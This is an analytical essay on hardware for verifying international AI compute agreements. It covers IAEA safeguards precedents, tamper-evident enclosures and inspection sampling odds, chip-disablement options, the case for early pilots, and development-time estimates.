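The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks what states declare about their nuclear material. Its cameras, seals and detectors spend months inside facilities run by the people it is checking, so its work is the closest precedent for adversarial deployment. In *Cybersecurity for Safeguards* (2017), Haddal, DeLand and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories point out that most equipment is fairly safe once its owner has installed it, whereas the IAEA's equipment is at greater risk after installation.

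They describe how a new device reaches the field:

1. Prototypes run in working nuclear facilities, where the testers look at how easy they are to use, how they affect the plant and what worries its operator.
2. An independent party looks for vulnerabilities. Member states run programs that develop equipment for the IAEA, and the reviewers have to come from a different state's program than the developers.
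3. The IAEA decides whether to authorize the device. It wants evidence on performance, vulnerabilities, data security and reliability, as well as user manuals and a training plan.
4. Before installation, staff run each system at headquarters. Equipment that will work unattended typically runs for 90 days, the usual time between inspectors' visits, and has to get through them without a failure.

A treaty partner might not trust FIPS testing done by a laboratory licensed by the US government. The second step addresses this problem, because reviewers from another state have less reason to overlook a planted weakness. No agency yet exists to carry out the third step for AI hardware. A national regulator could do it for domestic rules, but the parties to a treaty would have to create an inspectorate or agree on an existing one.

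Authorization often takes several years, according to Haddal and colleagues, and it can fail. *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010) warns that a bad result late in development can keep the IAEA from ever deploying the device. That is a good reason to let attackers study a design before anyone builds it.

The slow process can also weaken security. Haddal and colleagues warn that protections designed today may not suit the threats of five to ten years from now. They also recommend a new vulnerability review after every modification. Such reviews would be very difficult if governance hardware needed new firmware every three months, as Petrie and colleagues once suggested. Builders could make the reviews easier by keeping the parts that change small and separate from those already approved.

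Even simple devices take a long time to replace. The IAEA's metal seal, which is about the size of a coin, closes a container so that an inspector can later tell whether anyone has opened it. When the seal was over 40 years old, the IAEA publicly asked for ideas for a better one, preferably one that inspectors could check on site instead of at headquarters. The old seal had been in use for over 50 years by the time *The Process of Developing a New Passive Seal for Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021) described the work on a successor. The IAEA then made several of the new seals for early use and planned to expand from 2023. These ages are too rounded to date the project exactly, but they suggest that replacing the seal took years.

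### Is it enough to leave a trace?

None of these precedents settles how strong AI governance hardware has to be. Petrie and Aarne argue that tamper-evident enclosures are enough for verification, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. Ansari reaches a similar standard by analogy with the IAEA. He argues that the hardware should make cheating cost companies and non-state groups more than compliance would, and that any attack by a state on its own chips should leave evidence.

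On this view, an enclosure can be useful even if a skilled team can open it. The team would have to open many devices without leaving a trace on any, and the owner wouldn't know which ones the inspectors would pick.

The chance that inspections detect at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*k*, the same formula used for sampling records. Here *p* is the fraction of devices altered, *s* is the chance that an inspection notices an altered device, and *k* is the number of inspections.

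Suppose the owner has altered 1 percent of the devices. If inspections always detect tampering, 300 inspections will find at least one altered device with probability 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. If an inspection detects tampering only half the time, the probability drops to 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78 percent.

| Devices altered | Chance that an inspection notices | Chance that 300 inspections find one | Inspections needed for 95% |
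|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 95% | About 300 |
| 1% | 50% | 78% | About 600 |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 14% | About 6,000 |

The number of enclosures to inspect hardly depends on the size of the data center, so inspection is practical even at large sites. At half an hour each, 300 inspections take 150 hours, about a month's work for one person. IAEA's *Small device, big effect* reports that the agency verified over 17,000 passive seals in 2021. Checking 300 enclosures at each of 50 data centers would take a similar number of inspections, 15,000, though an electronic enclosure would probably take longer to check than a metal seal.

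But in a data center with 100,000 devices, 1 percent is 1,000 devices. An owner who needs only 100 altered devices has about a 74 percent chance of escaping detection in 300 perfect inspections, and one who needs a single device has a 99.7 percent chance. Random inspection is therefore effective against an owner who wants to lift the limits on a large training run, but nearly useless against one who wants to extract one signing key or steal one copy of a model.

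The calculation also assumes that the inspectors choose devices at random from a complete list and can see every one they choose. If the owner can report 1 percent of the devices as lost or under repair, those could be the altered ones, so the verifier should treat a missing device as a failed inspection until the owner produces it. The owner also must not be able to replace a damaged enclosure between the announcement of a visit and the inspectors' arrival.

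As with repeated telemetry checks, more inspections help only if misses are random. If one method of tampering leaves no visible trace, the owner will use that method and *s* will be zero. Petrie and Aarne mention Cold War seals that people could apparently defeat, but think it would probably be hard to do this to a large share of a data center's chips unnoticed. That seems right if the method takes hours per device and sometimes fails, but not if it is quick and reliable. An enclosure also would not reveal a backdoor that someone added to the chip at the factory.

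Inspectors will also flag some untouched devices, so the verifier needs a way to resolve false alarms, such as a laboratory examination that both sides accept.

The biggest gap, as in Lucid's testbed, is chips the owner never declared. If 300 inspections find no altered devices, and inspections never miss an alteration, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that the owner has altered no more than about 1 percent of the listed devices. Finding unlisted devices requires sales records, a chip registry, informants or other intelligence. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data center by its heat, though a small site near other industry would presumably be harder to spot.

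### Devices a state can't bypass

Inspectors can only find tampering after it has happened. If they visit every three months, an owner could bypass the limits and finish a run as long as Meta's 54-day Llama 3 training before the next visit. This may be acceptable for verification, because the other side would still find out and could respond, but it isn't acceptable if the hardware is supposed to stop the training.

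Petrie and Aarne therefore set a higher standard for enforcement, because a promise about future use isn't credible if a state can leave the agreement and keep using the chips without limits. They describe several ways for an enclosure to disable a chip permanently:

- Capacitors could send a destructive surge through the chip. Builders could add them to existing hardware.
- The chip could contain thousands or millions of tiny links that a high voltage permanently connects, and work only while the right ones are open. The manufacturer would have to design this in.
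- A small electrical pulse could ignite a reactive material on the chip's surface. This is the most experimental option.

All of these depend on the enclosure detecting the attack in time. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best existing enclosures, so by their standard nothing available today is good enough for enforcement against a state.

The political objections may be as serious as the technical ones. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote disablement, because it would give a few chip-producing states, led by the United States, power over everyone else's computing. He points out that even the IAEA can't switch off a nuclear facility remotely. Petrie and Aarne worry that a state could use the hardware for sabotage, for example by planting a flaw that introduces subtle errors into a rival's work.

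One compromise is to let chips always run in a slower basic mode that nobody can revoke. Petrie and Aarne argue that the limits achieve little if this mode is too fast, and that nobody can fix a security flaw in it without the owner's cooperation.

Some agreements don't need enforcement of this kind. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows members to withdraw with three months' notice, and IAEA seals don't prevent this. The seals help other states learn about a violation early enough to react. Whether early warning is enough for AI depends on how much a state could gain before others respond, rather than on the quality of the enclosure.

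### Pilots now

A third group doesn't want to wait for hardware to meet either standard. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect cheaters to get around today's chips and devices, but they still ask for pilot programs and would combine the hardware with interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Petrie and Aarne agree with much of this. They consider a system secure enough if most actors, in most circumstances, would lose more than they gain by cheating, and they count random inspections, intelligence and incentives for whistleblowers as part of the system.

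Suppose inspections have a 78 percent chance of exposing a violation, and whistleblowers and intelligence agencies each have an independent 30 percent chance. Together they would expose it about 89 percent of the time. The 30 percent figures are illustrative, and the calculation applies only to violations that all three could detect. Inspections would miss an undeclared data center entirely, for example.

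Waiting has disadvantages. Petrie and Aarne wanted governance hardware to be ready by 2027 because they expected a huge amount of data-center construction between 2025 and 2030, and thought that developers might still use that hardware and infrastructure after 2030. Ansari is more concerned about who makes the chips. A few governments could now require a few companies to add governance features, but this will no longer be possible if China or others learn to produce advanced chips in quantity.

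Petrie and Aarne support their standard with a poor example, the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say discouraged secret violations through impromptu inspections. The treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons program for nearly two decades after signing it. American and British experts visited some of the Soviet sites in 1991, but only after a defector had described the program. This history is better evidence that human sources are valuable than that imperfect inspections deter violations.

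The main risk of moving early is that people will trust a weak device. Ansari warns that a false sense of security could delay better ones. But Anderson's history suggests that security hardware improves mainly when someone has a reason to attack it. Smartcard customers wouldn't pay for serious security until about 1995, after satellite television had given pirates a reason to forge cards. Until states agree to limits on AI, nobody has much reason to break governance hardware, so builders have to hire people to try. The case for early pilots is therefore strong only if they include attackers. Even then, it doesn't justify making a treaty depend on the first version of a device.

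### How many years

Most published estimates of development time come from a small group of researchers.

| What they expect | Time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centers (Petrie and Aarne) | 1–3 years | Builders adapt existing seals, locks and cameras and avoid unproven technology |
| A complete system with an enclosure, a monitoring processor and automated checks (Petrie and Aarne) | 2–4 years | A major project, and easy integration through new firmware or added parts |
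| Governance hardware built into the chips that developers use for the most advanced AI (Petrie and Aarne) | 3.7–7.9 years | The manufacturer is actively working on it, and the amount of computing power keeps growing at its recent pace |
| On-chip metering of computation (CNAS, cited by Ansari) | 5.5–8 years | Leading chip companies develop it in 18 months to 4 years; widespread deployment takes another 4 |

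The third estimate adds two periods. Petrie and Aarne guess that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. They then use figures from the research institute Epoch AI to estimate that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If data center construction slowed, the old chips would matter for longer.

The last two estimates look similar but aren't independent, because Onni Aarne is an author of both reports. Harack, Trager and colleagues also estimated about five years for verifying rules on data-center computation, if states make a serious effort.

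The work doesn't look very large. Petrie and Aarne divide their complete system into four projects that they estimate would take about 52 to 92 person-years in total, and they suggest a budget of $10 million to $100 million. Longview Philanthropy's offer of $2 million to $10 million reaches, at most, the bottom of that range. Petrie and Aarne consider integration with current hardware the main uncertainty, and propose to reduce it by studying how often AI chips need maintenance and how much of that maintenance operators could avoid.

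These estimates don't cover everything a verifier would need. Petrie and Aarne recommend red-team attacks during the individual projects, but leave attacks on the finished system to follow-up work. If a review like the IAEA's took three years and started only after development, a tamper-evident enclosure would take four to six years instead of one to three. Reviewing prototypes during development would save some of that time. A flaw in the chip itself, like the two that Raspberry Pi couldn't fix on existing hardware, would add another round of design and manufacturing.

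There is also no estimate for an enclosure that could withstand a state openly trying to break it. Petrie and Aarne would make that a separate project, and suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security are better placed to judge whether it is possible.
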